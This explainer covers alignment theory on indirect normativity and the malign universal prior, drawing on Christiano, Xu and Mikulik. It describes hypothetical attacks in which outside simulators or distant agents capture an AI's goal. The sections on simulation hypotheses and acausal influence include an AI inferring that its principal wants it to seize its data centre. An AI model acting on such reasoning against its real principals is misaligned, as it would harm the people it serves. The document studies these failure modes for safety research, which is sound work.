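# How simulated and hypothetical humans could capture an AI's goal

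## Goals defined by pointing at people, and the priors used to find them

Indirect value specification gives an artificial intelligence (AI) a goal by referring to a person or a process instead of listing the things the AI should value. For example, the goal might be "do what these people would decide after long reflection" rather than a direct specification such as "maximise the number of paperclips". In AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, this approach is usually called indirect normativity, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* gives the example of a goal set by what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions. The principal is the human or group whose wishes the AI should serve.

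An AI whose goal is defined by pointing at a person has to work out who that person, its principal, is. Several writers have argued that a capable AI could get this wrong by giving weight to people who exist only in a simulation, in a counterfactual, or in a hypothesis that an outside agent has shaped.

### Why define a goal through a person

The main reason to define a goal by pointing at people is that nobody knows how to write the goal down. In *Indirect decision theory*, an essay on the wiki Arbital, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano writes that a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible world, could probably describe his preferences. But the function is likely to lack a simple specification, and even if it has one, he does not know it. He can still define the utility of a world as how good he would judge that world to be after an idealised process of reflection.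 The AI then has a definite quantity to estimate, and it can allow for its uncertainty about his eventual verdict when it acts. Christiano also applies the idea to actions. If the AI scores each action by how good he would judge it after reflection, its designers can leave hard questions about beliefs and decision theory to the reflection. In the earlier *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), Christiano tried to specify a goal of this type precisely, though he did not think it an adequate solution to the control problem.

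*Review of SuperIntelligence*, a critique of Bostrom's book, disputes his view that implementing ethical behaviour is an especially difficult problem in AI research. If the review is right, there is less need to define an AI's goal through anyone's hypothetical judgement.

An AI might be told to do what Alice, who types at its terminal, would want. Eliezer Yudkowsky's wiki page *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI*, last updated in 2016, discusses a similar AI, which identifies "programmers" in its environment as the cause of the keystrokes it senses, models them, and cares about what they really wanted it to do.

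Alice's AI receives only keystrokes and perhaps camera images, so it has to infer that a woman with wishes of her own is typing. This inference is part of its world model, the account it builds of what lies behind its inputs. To follow the instruction, the AI has to form hypotheses that explain the inputs, find whoever fits the description "Alice, who types at the terminal" in each one, estimate what that person would want, and weight the answers by the probability of each hypothesis. A hypothesis with a different typist contributes different wishes. Anything that changes the probabilities of the hypotheses therefore changes what the AI tries to do, even if the instruction stays the same.

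Today's training methods contain no such search. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback and direct preference optimisation as based on the assumptions that a reward or utility function models human preferences well and that optimising it will produce aligned behaviour. Developers collect the judgements from actual people, so the system does not have to locate those people. No deployed system is known to have failed by serving the wrong, hypothetical human. The evidence for this kind of failure is mostly argument, with some theorems about idealised agents. In a comment on Arbital's copy of Yudkowsky's page, Christiano endorsed thinking about "weird failure modes" but did not think the field should focus on them for now. He sympathised with AI researchers who saw the topic as a distraction from more pressing failures.

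### Priors and description length

A prior is the set of probabilities that a reasoner assigns to hypotheses before seeing any evidence. Bayesian updating is the rule for revising them. The reasoner multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by its likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data if that hypothesis is true, and then rescales the results so that they sum to one. For two hypotheses the rescaling cancels out:

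odds after the data = prior odds × (likelihood under the first ÷ likelihood under the second)

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) uses a watch that shows 1 p.m. to illustrate why prior odds matter. It could be 1 p.m. and the watch is right, 3 p.m. and the watch is two hours slow, or 10 a.m. and a friend has set the watch forward three hours as a joke. Each explanation accounts perfectly for the position of the hands, so the likelihoods are equal. A person who believes the watch is right is therefore relying on a prior.

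The standard theoretical proposal for a reasoner that must consider every possible account of the world is to favour simple accounts. It measures simplicity by description length, which is the number of bits in the shortest program that produces something in a chosen programming language. A string of one thousand 9s has a short program because a loop can print it, while a string of one thousand random digits has no program much shorter than itself.

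The universal prior, also called the Solomonoff prior after the mathematician Ray Solomonoff, turns description length into probability by giving each program of L bits a weight proportional to 2^−L. This is the probability of producing a particular L-bit program by flipping a fair coin for each bit. *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014) defines the universal prior of a string as the probability that a universal computer, one that can run any program, produces output beginning with that string when given a random program generated this way.

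Suppose two programs each reproduce everything the AI has observed, and one is 300 bits long and the other 310. Their prior weights are in the ratio 2^−300 to 2^−310. Both give the data probability one, so the likelihoods cancel, and the odds are 2^10, or 1,024 to 1, in favour of the shorter program. If these were the only two candidates, the longer one would have a probability of just under 0.1%.

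Evidence can overturn that head start only where the hypotheses make different predictions; otherwise the odds stay where the prior put them. If the shorter hypothesis gave each new bit of data a probability of one half, while the longer one correctly predicted each bit with certainty, every new bit would double the odds in favour of the longer one. Ten bits would make the two equally likely, and twenty would put the longer one ahead by 1,024 to 1. The number of rival programs also matters, because 1,024 distinct 310-bit programs together have the same prior weight as one 300-bit program.

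Rathmanner and Hutter explain that prediction with the universal prior has a strong guarantee. If the true environment is deterministic and has a description length of K bits, the total probability that the method places on wrong next observations, summed over all time, is at most K times the natural logarithm of 2. For an environment of 1,000 bits, that is about 693. Since the sum is finite, the errors must shrink towards zero. But the theorem concerns predictions, and Rathmanner and Hutter also point out that a reasoner can predict well without identifying the correct hypothesis. That is convenient for forecasting stock prices or the weather, but it leaves a gap for an AI told to serve Alice. The AI can predict keystrokes well without finding the correct explanation of them, and Alice is part of that explanation.

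No program can compute the universal prior exactly, so practical methods can at best approximate it. The prior also depends on the choice of programming language, although switching languages lengthens a description by at most the length of an interpreter for the old language written in the new one. Rathmanner and Hutter treat the remaining arbitrariness as mostly a philosophical nuisance, provided that the language is "natural", a term they admit has no rigorous definition. That seems reasonable when new data keep distinguishing the hypotheses, because the data eventually outweigh a fixed difference in the prior. But if two hypotheses fit all the data equally well, only the prior separates them, and a different choice of language could reverse a 10-bit gap in their description lengths.

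### A second explanation for the same keystrokes

An outside simulator is an agent elsewhere, real or hypothesised, that simulates the AI or its principal to influence what the AI does. A simulation hypothesis is a hypothesis in the AI's world model that an outside simulator's computer produces the AI's observations.

For Alice's AI, the ordinary explanation is a universe with familiar physics in which a woman sits in an office and types. On a simulation hypothesis, the universe may have quite different physics, and somebody in it has built a large computer that runs a replica of the office and passes the replica's keystrokes to the AI. If the simulator has been careful, every keystroke, camera frame and timestamp matches what the ordinary explanation predicts. The likelihoods are then equal, so the odds between the two explanations remain the prior odds however long the record grows.

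The explanations differ over who fits the description of Alice. Under the ordinary explanation, she is a woman on Earth. Under the simulation hypothesis, the description may fit the replica, or the operator who decides what the replica types. If the operator would like the AI to seize its data centre, the AI could conclude that "Alice" wants this, even with no error in its record of the past. A simulation hypothesis can also match everything up to today and then diverge from the ordinary explanation tomorrow, at a moment the simulator chose.

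Proponents of the malign prior argument hold that the universal prior gives substantial weight to hypotheses containing agents who steer its predictions for their own ends. They deny that the simulation hypothesis must have the longer program and so be less probable, even though it seems to contain the whole office plus the machinery around it. Even a hypothesis with low probability can cause harm. If an AI maximises expected value and puts the odds against the simulation at 1,024 to 1, it will take an action that would gain more than 1,024 times as much under the simulation hypothesis as it would lose under the ordinary one.

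### Influence without contact

An agent far away would need some reason to use computing power on replicas of Alice's office, and one possible reason comes from logical decision theory. In this family of decision theories, an agent treats its choice as also settling the choices of others who compute the same thing. Suppose two copies of one program sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. An agent that considers only the physical effects of its choice will defect, because it gets more by defecting whatever the other copy does, and both copies end up with 1. An agent that follows logical decision theory recognizes that both copies run the same computation and must return the same answer, so the only possible outcomes are 3 each or 1 each, and it cooperates.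 Yudkowsky applies the idea to a distant superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, and a local AI that models it. The distant AI may treat its decision to run simulations as also settling what the local AI expects it to do.

Acausal influence is influence that one agent has on another through the other's reasoning about it, with no physical contact between them. Without receiving any signal, Alice's AI might argue that powerful agents elsewhere would benefit from running replicas of the office, conclude that it is probably inside one, and revise its opinion of who Alice is. Yudkowsky notes that the immediate harm comes from the AI's own model of the distant agent, and that the distant agent would do best if the AI expected simulations that were never run. The reasoning need not involve simulating the other agent either. *acausal normalcy* argues that two such agents could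 reach an agreement with far less computation by writing out arguments or formal proofs about each other. An acausal attack is a distant agent's use of acausal influence to turn the AI away from its principal's wishes.

### Three people the AI might serve in Alice's place

A simulated Alice is a copy of her running on somebody else's computer. If the copy has Alice's memories and values, an AI that serves her would in one sense be serving the right character. But whoever runs the computer controls what she sees and what happens to her, and can threaten or reward her. The AI may also neglect the Alice on Earth because it assigns most of its probability to worlds where she does not exist.

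A goal can refer to a counterfactual Alice whether or not there is an outside simulator. An instruction to do what Alice would decide after a thousand years of careful thought refers to a version of her who has never lived and never will. The AI has to infer how this Alice would behave, and some proposals make the inference explicit by including an emulated human, a computation that reproduces how a particular person would behave. Her thousand years have to take place in some environment, with books, tools and perhaps computers of her own, and what she encounters there may change her answer. She might become unlike the real Alice or come under the influence of something in that environment.

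A constructed Alice is a mind, or a program that passes for one, that an adversary builds to fit the AI's description of its principal and to want what the adversary wants. The adversary does not need to copy anyone. If the description amounts to "whoever typed these ten thousand keystrokes", the constructed Alice has to account for those keystrokes, but she need not share any values with the real Alice.

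## Finding one human with the shortest program

To serve Alice's considered judgement, an AI needs a definition of Alice that also covers situations she has never been in. Christiano's 2012 formalisation begins with a method for writing such a definition. In a later reply in the forum thread *What is paul-boxing?*, he describes this step as putting a human in a box and modelling her as "the simplest model consistent with the observed input/output behavior". To his knowledge, the formalisation as a whole was the first precise goal that was "not terrible", meaning that an AI could pursue it without restrictions and not obviously cause a disaster. Four months before the formalisation, in *Hazards for formal specifications*, Christiano (2011) had discussed how formal definitions can go wrong.

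Suppose Alice spends a month in a sealed room with a screen and a keyboard, and her colleagues log all the text on the screen and every key she presses. Many programs would output her keystrokes when given the screen text. The definition uses the shortest one, and its output for new text counts as Alice's response. No computer could complete the search for this program, but nobody has to carry it out. The definition fixes an answer, and the AI estimates it, much as a mathematician can estimate a number too large to compute.

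The definition doesn't require the program to contain a person. If the log holds 10,000 keystrokes at five bits each, a program could store them in 50,000 bits or fewer and return nonsense for any input outside the log. Each further keystroke makes this program longer, while a program that simulates Alice generates her next keystrokes from the same code. A long enough log therefore favours simulation, but it doesn't determine what the program simulates.

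### Four programs that type like Alice

In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020), Mark Xu imagines someone using the universal prior to predict what a human types next, and lists four programs that could make the prediction.

| What the program simulates | What its code has to describe | How it gets from the simulation to Alice's typing |
|---|---|---|
| The room | Alice and her surroundings in detail | Easily, since the simulation centres on her |
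| The Earth | The state of the planet when the simulation starts | A place and time on Earth |
| The universe | Physical laws and the state at the beginning of time | A place and time in the whole history of the universe |
| Another universe that simulates ours | The laws and starting state of that other universe | A rule for reading what its inhabitants transmit |

The larger simulations are candidates only because the universal prior ignores running time. A program that would take trillions of years to finish has the same weight as one of equal length that finishes instantly.

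Xu thinks the universe probably takes fewer bits to simulate than the Earth or part of it, because the universe had simpler initial conditions. A human brain has on the order of 10^14 synapses, the connections between its nerve cells. If a faithful simulation of the room needed one bit for each synapse, its code would be about 10^14 bits long. A program that starts from the beginning of time doesn't need to specify any synapses, because Alice's brain forms during the run, but it does need a way to find her.

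### The cost of an address

Picking out one item among N takes log₂ N bits if there is no shortcut. The figures below use this rule to illustrate the scale of the problem, not to estimate the length of any real program.

The observable universe has a volume of about 3.6 × 10^80 cubic metres, so naming one cubic metre of it takes 268 bits. The universe is about 13.8 billion years old, or 4.4 × 10^17 seconds, so naming one second takes another 59 bits. A naive address for the place and moment at which Alice starts typing therefore takes 327 bits.

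Locating a cubic metre on the Earth takes 70 bits, and locating a second within a given year takes 25. The Earth program's address is therefore 232 bits shorter than the universe program's, which is 29 bytes, or about half a line of text. The Earth program is shorter overall only if its description of the planet, including every ocean and nervous system, is less than 29 bytes longer than a description of how the universe began. On these figures, the universe program is much shorter.

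The 327 bits don't include the physical laws or two other items that could be much larger. One comes from quantum mechanics, which gives only probabilities for many events. On one interpretation, all the outcomes happen, each in its own branch of the universe, and a program that computes every branch has to select one that contains Alice. Each fifty-fifty event that has to go a particular way adds one bit. If Alice's existence and her log depend on ten thousand such events, the selection takes ten thousand bits, far more than the 327. These extra bits also weaken the case against the Earth program, which starts after most of those events have happened.

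The program also needs a rule for turning matter into text. One cubic metre holds Alice's head, her hands, part of a desk and a lot of air. Narrowing the address from a metre to a millimetre and from a second to a millisecond adds only 40 bits, but the program still has to identify certain movements of charge in a keyboard cable as the letter "e". Xu expects picking out the typing to require a very complicated procedure, which would make the total complexity of the program quite high.

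A program could store the opening of Alice's log instead of the coordinates and search the simulated universe for a match. On average this doesn't make the program shorter, because with 2^327 places to look, an opening that carries fewer than about 327 bits of information will turn up matches by chance.

### The same data at a cheaper address

A detour through another universe might not make a program longer. To show why, Xu invents a programming language, python^10, in which the programmer has to type each letter ten times in a row or the computer deletes it. The rule does not apply to text inside quotation marks, and the language's exec command runs quoted text as ordinary Python. The shortest way to write almost any program in python^10 is therefore to write it in Python, put it in quotation marks and call exec. A simpler universe whose inhabitants simulate ours could serve the same purpose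 as exec.

An outside simulator can put a copy of Alice's log at a position that is easy to describe, whereas Alice didn't choose her own position in the universe for that purpose. Suppose the simulator's universe runs in discrete ticks, and a program has to specify the tick at which to start reading. An arbitrary tick number of about 300 binary digits takes about 300 bits to write down, but 2^300 takes only nine bits for the exponent and a short instruction to raise two to that power. A simulator who wants such programs to find the log will therefore start transmitting at a tick like 2^300.

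Xu makes the same point about the output channel, the rule by which a program that simulates a whole universe picks which bits to output as its prediction. His example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule based on their neighbours. A being in the grid might reason that the cells that were on at the start are simpler to specify than other cells, and that reporting a cell's state directly is simpler than reporting its opposite. It would then try to control the cells near the starting pattern. It could also use many channels at once. If a simulator puts copies of the log at 2^20 places, each with an arbitrary 327-bit address, the programs that read them have as much total weight as one program with a 307-bit address.

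Xu also guesses that the whole program would take about 16 bytes, or 128 bits, and considers 10 to 1,000 bytes a reasonable range. Programmers competing to write the shortest code have written the Game of Life in as few as 6 bytes, and a friend of Xu's estimates that its real information content is closer to 4. He allows 8 bytes for a starting pattern on an eight-by-eight grid, one that eventually gives rise to intelligent life, and 2 for the output channel.

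At 128 bits, the detour would be less than half as long as the naive address in our universe. But the upper end of the range is 8,000 bits, and the estimate is uncertain in at least two places. Xu says that he is no expert on the starting pattern, and his evidence for it comes from much simpler patterns, one of ten cells that grows forever and a self-replicator of twelve cells in a related game. The 6 bytes are the shortest of several answers in different programming languages, and the longest is 96. The difference is 720 bits, more than twice the naive address. Xu takes the minimum because simulators can concentrate on whichever languages give their own universe a short program. If one language has to be fixed in advance, the choice could determine whether the detour is shorter than the naive address.

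The simulators also have to transmit Alice's log in particular, out of everything that ever happened in our universe. This need not bring back the 327 bits, because a criterion can be much shorter than coordinates. *Complexity and Intelligence* describes a program that simulates 10^44 organisms, sets them to compete and prints the highest scorer. However intricate the winner is, its description need be no longer than the code for the tournament and the scoring rule. "The person whose log will define the goal of a powerful AI" is a similar criterion, and simulators could apply it to their simulation of our universe.

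The universe program could use the same criterion instead of coordinates, but its code would then have to specify how to recognise a person, a log and an AI in a mass of particles. The program that simulates another universe needs no such code, because that universe's inhabitants evolve during the run, learn to recognise these things and do the searching themselves. Their work replaces the bits that the universe program needs for Alice's address and the reading rule. This is the main reason to think that simulating another universe could take a shorter program.

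The saving shrinks if the simulators are interested in many people, because picking out one of a thousand logs at equally prominent addresses takes about ten more bits. The saving also depends on whether any simulators exist who want to make the effort, which is part of the wider argument about the universal prior.

One could object that intelligent beings take so long to evolve that by then they can't control the simplest places to read from, such as a cell at tick zero. Xu reports Christiano's reply that a program that predicts Alice by simulating her directly also has to start reading at a late moment, when she sits down to type. Both programs need a complicated description of where to read, so the objection isn't specific to the simulators. Their programs only have to be simple relative to others that predict equally well.

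### More data leaves the tie in place

In the *paul-boxing* thread, someone worried that a slightly wrong simulation of a brain would behave nothing like the person. Christiano replied that this makes a person easier to specify. If small mistakes in a model lead to bad predictions, observations of the person will quickly rule out the wrong models. He compared a brain to a computer, which also does nothing useful after random bit flips, though this hardly affects predictions about a working computer.

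This is a good answer for models that get Alice wrong, but a careful outside simulator gets her right up to the end of the log. A longer log therefore doesn't change the prior odds between the simulator's program and the ordinary universe program. Random noise in the log doesn't help either. If no theory can predict the noise, both programs need roughly the same number of extra bits to encode it.

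Small differences in program length matter more under Christiano's wording than under the universal prior, which spreads its weight over all the programs that fit. If one program is one bit shorter than another, the prior gives it two thirds of their combined weight and the longer one a third. A definition that names *the simplest* model gives all the weight to the shorter program, so a one-bit error in estimating the two lengths could change which program it picks as Alice.

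This matters because the two programs can disagree about things outside the log. The log is only used to identify Alice, but the definition is meant for inputs she never received, and there are no data for those inputs that the programs have to match.

Programs can diverge here even without an adversary. Alice's keystrokes pass through her keyboard cable and are also saved in a file on her colleagues' disk. Two programs can simulate the same universe, with one reading the cable and the other reading the file. They agree on the whole log. For a screen text that Alice never saw, the first returns what she would have typed, while the second returns whatever would have ended up on the disk, including the effects of a software fault or a colleague's edits. If the file takes fewer bits to locate than the cable, the definition refers to the file.

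An outside simulator can diverge from Alice deliberately. The program passes each new screen text into the simulator's universe and reads a reply from the output channel. As long as the texts match the log, the simulator returns Alice's real keystrokes. When a text isn't in the log, the simulator can infer that somebody is now using the definition for its real purpose, and can answer as it likes. Xu argues that this switch need not make the program longer, even though "copy Alice, then stop copying her" is a more complicated instruction than "copy Alice". The code only has to describe a universe, and the beings in it work out the strategy for themselves.

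*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes a related use of the universal prior in which predictions are eventually checked. People ask a predictor based on the prior for the bits that a human in a sealed room will produce after thinking for a year. They act on the prediction before the year is over, so a false one can do damage. When the year ends, they feed the human's actual bits to the predictor, which lowers the weight of every program that got them wrong. No such correction is possible if Alice's goal-setting verdict comes from a thousand years of reflection that never take place.

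### Limits on computation and other repairs

One natural fix is to limit how much computation the program may use. If the limit allows a simulation of Alice and her box but not of a planet, it rules out the Earth and universe programs. It also rules out any program that simulates another universe, unless that universe takes very little computation to run.

The room program is left, and it has to describe Alice's brain itself, so the log has to supply much more information. A million keystrokes at five bits each come to five million bits, while the brain, at one bit per synapse, was put at 10^14 bits, twenty million times as much. Many different brains would have typed exactly what Alice typed. The shortest program would describe the simplest of them, and the simplest mind that fits a month of typing could lack much of what makes Alice's judgement worth consulting. Detailed brain scans would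 narrow the choice, and a computation limit makes most sense together with data of that kind. Whoever sets the limit also has to know roughly how much computation a brain needs, because a limit that is too low excludes Alice and one that is too high lets some of the simulators back in. Other proposals make a program's weight fall gradually as it uses more time or memory.

A more direct repair is to supply the person's code instead of inferring it from behaviour. A commenter on *Formalize the meaning of "a value system for a physicalist agent"* distinguishes a black box, an agent known through observations, from a white box, an agent whose source code is available. For a human, a white box would mean whole brain emulation, a working copy of the brain in software. If the code is supplied, the AI doesn't have to choose between candidate programs, so it can't pick a simulator's program by mistake.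 But the commenter thinks it far too risky to delay loading values into an AI until brain emulation is available, and expects that the eventual solution will not be entirely white box.

In the *paul-boxing* thread, Christiano calls the modelling step mostly superseded by his later proposals and adds that, realistically, it was never necessary. He considered it more important to see what a person would in fact decide in a favourable environment, which was also part of the 2012 proposal. He also argues that nobody should specify values through a definition of a human mind or through language, because such descriptions are weak. He would use them only to point at an instruction such as "do whatever it is that people want", from which the AI could conclude that it should ask people when the time comes. Such an instruction is less fragile because an AI with only a rough idea of what people are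 can still find someone to ask.

That does reduce the need for precision. If the AI asks the actual Alice, the definition doesn't have to predict what she would have typed. Asking her may not remove the problem of the outside simulator, who never relied on the description of Alice being vague. An AI that considers a simulation hypothesis probable can ask its question, receive a reply on its terminal, and still believe the reply came from the simulator's copy of the room. Christiano also allows for a version in which the question is asked inside a hypothetical simulation, and that version again needs a model of the person who answers.

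## Simulated reasoners inside the universal prior

A program that simulates another universe threatens Alice's AI only if somebody in that universe wants to imitate her log. In his 2016 essay *What does the universal prior actually look like?*, Paul Christiano argued that such beings exist in the relevant sense. In his example, engineers record the bits from an AI's camera, predict the next bits with the universal prior, and base an economically significant decision on the result. He thought simulated agents were probably the largest influence on such a prediction. His argument has five steps.

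1. Some very short programs generate whole universes with simple laws.
2. In some of these universes, if they run for long enough, agents with preferences appear and gradually take control of their surroundings.
3. The agents discover the laws of their universe and see that a short program describes it. They infer that beings elsewhere may be using that program as a hypothesis, and they work out which parts of their universe would be the simplest output channels.
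4. They write accurate predictions of somebody else's data into those channels. The programs that read the channels keep their weight, while programs that predict wrongly lose theirs.
5. When an important decision depends on the next prediction, they write whatever will move the decision in their favour.

The universal prior's predictions depend on what the agents in these programs would do, even if nobody runs the programs. Each program determines what its agents would do, just as the definition of pi determines digits that nobody has computed.

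The agents would manipulate the prediction for what they could gain in the universe where somebody uses it. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* gives the contrived example of people who use the prior to decide which program to write and run next. Agents who controlled the prediction could supply a program that contains them.

### Short programs and what they contain

Christiano guessed that Turing machines with only two to four states could probably produce universes hospitable to life. A Turing machine is an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, and its number of states measures how many rules it has. Excluding programs that do nothing interesting, he thought the agents could plausibly have more than a millionth or a billionth of the prior's weight, which corresponds to a penalty of 20 to 30 bits.

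Xu's guess is much less favourable to the agents. If the universe and its output channel take 16 bytes, the weight is 2^−128, or about 3 × 10^−39, and his range of 10 to 1,000 bytes allows far smaller values. His figure isn't strictly comparable with Christiano's, because the two writers use different languages and Christiano leaves out the dull programs. Neither has an example of a short program in which intelligent life evolves, so the first step rests on a guess about size, though the idea that simple rules can produce complicated results is well supported.

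The second step seems easier to accept. Xu argues that evolution is a simple regularity that should occur in many universes, and that agents with almost any preferences have reason to expand their influence. He adds that one suitable universe is enough. Most agents could be too complicated or uninterested, as long as one group is simple compared with the other programs that predict equally well.

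The python^10 example shows why it matters that the route passes through agents. In that language, the shortest way to write almost anything is to pass quoted text to ordinary Python. If the designers of python^10 had made it safer than Python, for instance by preventing programs from reading passwords, the shortest programs would still lack this protection, because their real instructions would run in Python. Similarly, someone who predicts a camera's output may expect the hypotheses to contain lenses, light and wiring, none of which has goals. But if the shortest hypothesis goes through an inhabited universe, the prediction depends on what the inhabitants want.

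### Finding a channel to write on

Xu illustrates an output channel with a program that simulates our universe and, every hour from the year 2100, prints a 1 if the Moon has a cubic metre of iron on it and a 0 otherwise. Anyone who could move the iron would control what the program prints. This program is complicated, so it has very little weight, and agents would look for channels with shorter descriptions.

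Christiano later retold the argument as a story about our own descendants, in an exchange under *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*. In the story, our descendants find that a Turing machine with 22 states describes their physics, and they devote a tiny fraction of their resources to the possibility that somebody is using that machine to make predictions. They don't know which output rule applies, so they try many. They run physics experiments at unprecedented energies, arrange matter into structures that a crude output rule would detect, and build vast numbers of cameras, without ever finding out whether any of it worked.

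One objection is that humanity may be unable to reach the simplest channels, because most of our universe is too far away for our signals to arrive. Christiano answers the objection about channels that start too early by pointing out that an honest program also needs an awkward reading rule. His reply is good and applies here too, but it doesn't settle which program's rule is shorter.

Christiano thinks the agents' rule is far shorter. He asks the reader to imagine that our physics is the Game of Life. The camera's data would then be a magnetised patch on a hard drive, which is a nearly random arrangement of cells moving rapidly through the grid, and a program would need a lot of extra code to read it. A civilisation that knew the rules of the grid could build a beacon in whatever form was easiest to read. He concedes that the camera comes earlier in history and sits in a world with fewer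 remarkable structures, so a rule like "find something interesting and read it" has less to search through. He considers both effects small but offers no calculation. His opponent denies that the agents could know enough about the output rule to aim at it.

A channel might also be too fast. A very simple rule would read one cell at every tick of the clock, and no civilisation could simulate a day on Earth between two ticks. Xu replies that a civilisation could finish the simulation first, store the results and broadcast them afterwards. This solves the problem of computing time, but the laws of a universe might still make it impossible to set a cell at will on every tick. In that case, Xu expects the civilisation to use the simplest channel it can control. Nobody knows how many more bits it would take to describe that channel.

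The reading rule could also let the agents choose when the output begins. A response to Vlad Mikulik's 2018 clarification of the argument suggested a program that starts printing when a certain short pattern appears at a certain place. If the pattern is unlikely to occur naturally, the agents can take as long as they like to prepare before producing it.

### Accurate until it matters

One objection, which Xu calls "malign implies complex," is that a program that predicts correctly and then lies must be longer than an honest one. But as in Alice's case, the agents work out the plan themselves, so the code needn't contain it. Christiano compared the objection to saying that the shortest program for the universe must be longer than the shortest program for the Earth in 1997, because a simulation of the universe includes that Earth. But the universe program could be much shorter, since it produces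 that Earth from simple laws.

This is the strongest reply because it refutes the claim that the deceptive program *must* be longer without relying on any estimate. The honest program could still be shorter for other reasons.

The agents also have to want to do this. Christiano accepts that some might keep predicting accurately forever, but he expects most to have an agenda. If only one civilisation in a thousand adopts the strategy, he reduces its weight by a factor of a thousand, or about 10 bits. In the later story, a civilisation can also save resources by leaving the attempt to chance. If it tries with a probability of 1% and otherwise uses no resources, it loses about 7 bits.

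A program that prints a false bit loses all its weight as soon as the true bit arrives, so each program can make only one false prediction. The guarantee on the universal prior's errors allows this, because it limits their total but not when they occur.

Agents could instead promote the correct prediction. Mikulik argues that even this would corrupt the prior, because most of the weight behind the true continuation would come from programs containing agents who had chosen to support it. That weight would no longer carry much information about the world that produced the data.

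### The anthropic update

So far the agents have only matched the honest program. A step that Christiano calls the anthropic update is supposed to give them an advantage. Agents gain nothing by predicting data that nobody consults, so they can ignore almost everything that happens in other universes and concentrate on data that somebody feeds into a universal prior before making an important decision. Since a forecaster's probabilities have to sum to one, any probability the agents take away from irrelevant data can go to the relevant data.

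Suppose an honest program needs 300 bits to pick out one data stream, including the rule for reading it, and that one stream in 2^50 (about a quadrillion) feeds an important decision. Agents who divide their effort equally among the important streams are choosing among 2^250 of them, which takes 250 bits, 50 fewer than the honest program needs. If there is a 1% chance that they try at all, that adds 7 bits and reduces the advantage to 43. Assuming that the two universes are equally easy to specify, the agents' program is then shorter whenever the basic description of their output channel takes fewer than 43 bits.

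Xu estimates the saving in two parts. The first comes from there being many universal priors, one for each programming language. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) calls the choice of machine that defines the language a big open question with no answer in sight. Agents can concentrate on users whose language happens to give the agents' own universe a short description. Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses such a language, which would save the agents 20 to 30 bits. The second part comes from concentrating on important decisions, which saves another 10 bits if one decision in a thousand matters enough to influence.

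A standard reply to worries about the choice of language is that different versions of the prior converge as data accumulate (Neth 2022, *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*). This convergence is little help against agents who match the data until deviating serves their goals.

The combined saving of 30 to 40 bits is also small compared with the uncertainty about the universes' description lengths, for which Xu's range spans nearly 8,000 bits. Most of that uncertainty cancels out if the honest program has to simulate a universe of similar complexity. But if our universe is a few hundred bits simpler than the simplest one with suitable agents, the update is far too small to make up the difference.

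In a separate argument, Xu argues that the data before an important decision will show that somebody is using the universal prior, which language defines it, and that the decision is important. Xu estimates that this takes at least a megabyte of raw information, and concludes that every program that still fits the data will be at least a million bytes long. Specifying a universe with agents would take no more than 1,000 of those bytes, which leaves almost the whole million to specify agents who care about this particular decision.

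Xu admits to "some cart-horse issues" with the estimate. Another problem is that a megabyte of data requires a megabyte of program only if the data can't be compressed. The program that simulates our universe can generate a log of any length from physical laws, an address and a reading rule. If these take up much less than a million bytes, the agents have much less room than he supposes.

An honest program might make the same selection without any agents. Its instruction would be something like "find a data stream that somebody feeds into this prior before an important decision, and print it". The code would have to define a decision, importance and the prior itself, and defining the prior means describing the programming language within that same language. Christiano replied that this would typically take far more bits than specifying a universe where agents evolve and make the selection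 themselves.

The update gives the agents an advantage only if that reply is right. The reply is plausible, but Christiano agreed in a discussion of Mikulik's post that everything depends on the additive constants, which are the fixed numbers of bits that each approach requires. Nobody has calculated these constants for any realistic case.

Christiano also puts the update in terms of forecasting scores. Let q be the distribution of all the data that people feed into the universal prior before important decisions. Score a forecaster by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. If the data come from q, then for any other distribution r,

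Σ q(x) log q(x) ≥ Σ q(x) log r(x)

so no forecaster has a better average score than one who uses q. With a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, for example, someone who forecasts 90% gains about half a bit per toss over someone who forecasts 50%. Agents who have worked out q will therefore tend to gain weight as data come in. The inequality is a theorem, but its average covers every place where somebody uses the prior. For one particular camera, a program that simulates exactly that camera can do better, provided it isn't too long. The agents also have to know q, and learning it could be expensive.

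### Costs, motives and rivals

The universal prior doesn't penalise long running times, but the agents have to take them into account. To find out which data matter, they have to simulate other universes, using computing power they could put towards something they value at home. Xu answers that the computation required is roughly fixed while the number of universes they might influence is large, and that some civilisations will have far more computing power than others. He considers the size of the burden an empirical question.

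Christiano himself conceded that the universal prior could turn out to be benign on real data if exact simulations of history predict much better than approximate ones but take too much computation to run. An AI that only reasons about the prior would not be much safer, because it could not check a simulation's historical accuracy any better than the simulators could. The reply about computation is therefore a guess about how much computing power distant civilisations have, and whether the prior is benign could depend on it.

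Mikulik mainly doubts that agents would have a motive to manipulate the universal prior. Because no one can compute it, agents who expect nobody to act on it have little to gain, though a few might manipulate it by mistake. Xu considers the related possibility that if every civilisation concludes that the prior is malign and refuses to use it, manipulators have nothing to gain and may stop trying. But if nobody manipulated the prior, it would be worth using again, which would give manipulators a reason to return. Christiano argued that manipulation would settle at the level where further attempts would not be worthwhile, and that manipulators would still hold a large majority of the weight there. This conclusion relies on his earlier view that gaining influence takes few resources.

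If many civilisations try, they will want different things, and their efforts might cancel out. Xu gives two reasons why they might not. First, weight falls exponentially with program length. A universe whose program is 20 bits shorter than its nearest rival has about a million times the weight, so a single civilisation could dominate a prediction. This follows from the definition of the prior, but only if the leading candidates differ by that much. Second, Xu expects civilisations with different values to care about different decisions.

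If a hundred equally weighted civilisations compete for the same decision, Xu suggests that each could act with 1% probability. On average one would act, and each would expect a hundredth of the gains. They would all have to keep to this arrangement without any contact, and Xu appeals to functional decision theory, a logical decision theory, to explain how they could. This is his weakest reply, because it assumes that beings with unknown minds reason in a particular way.

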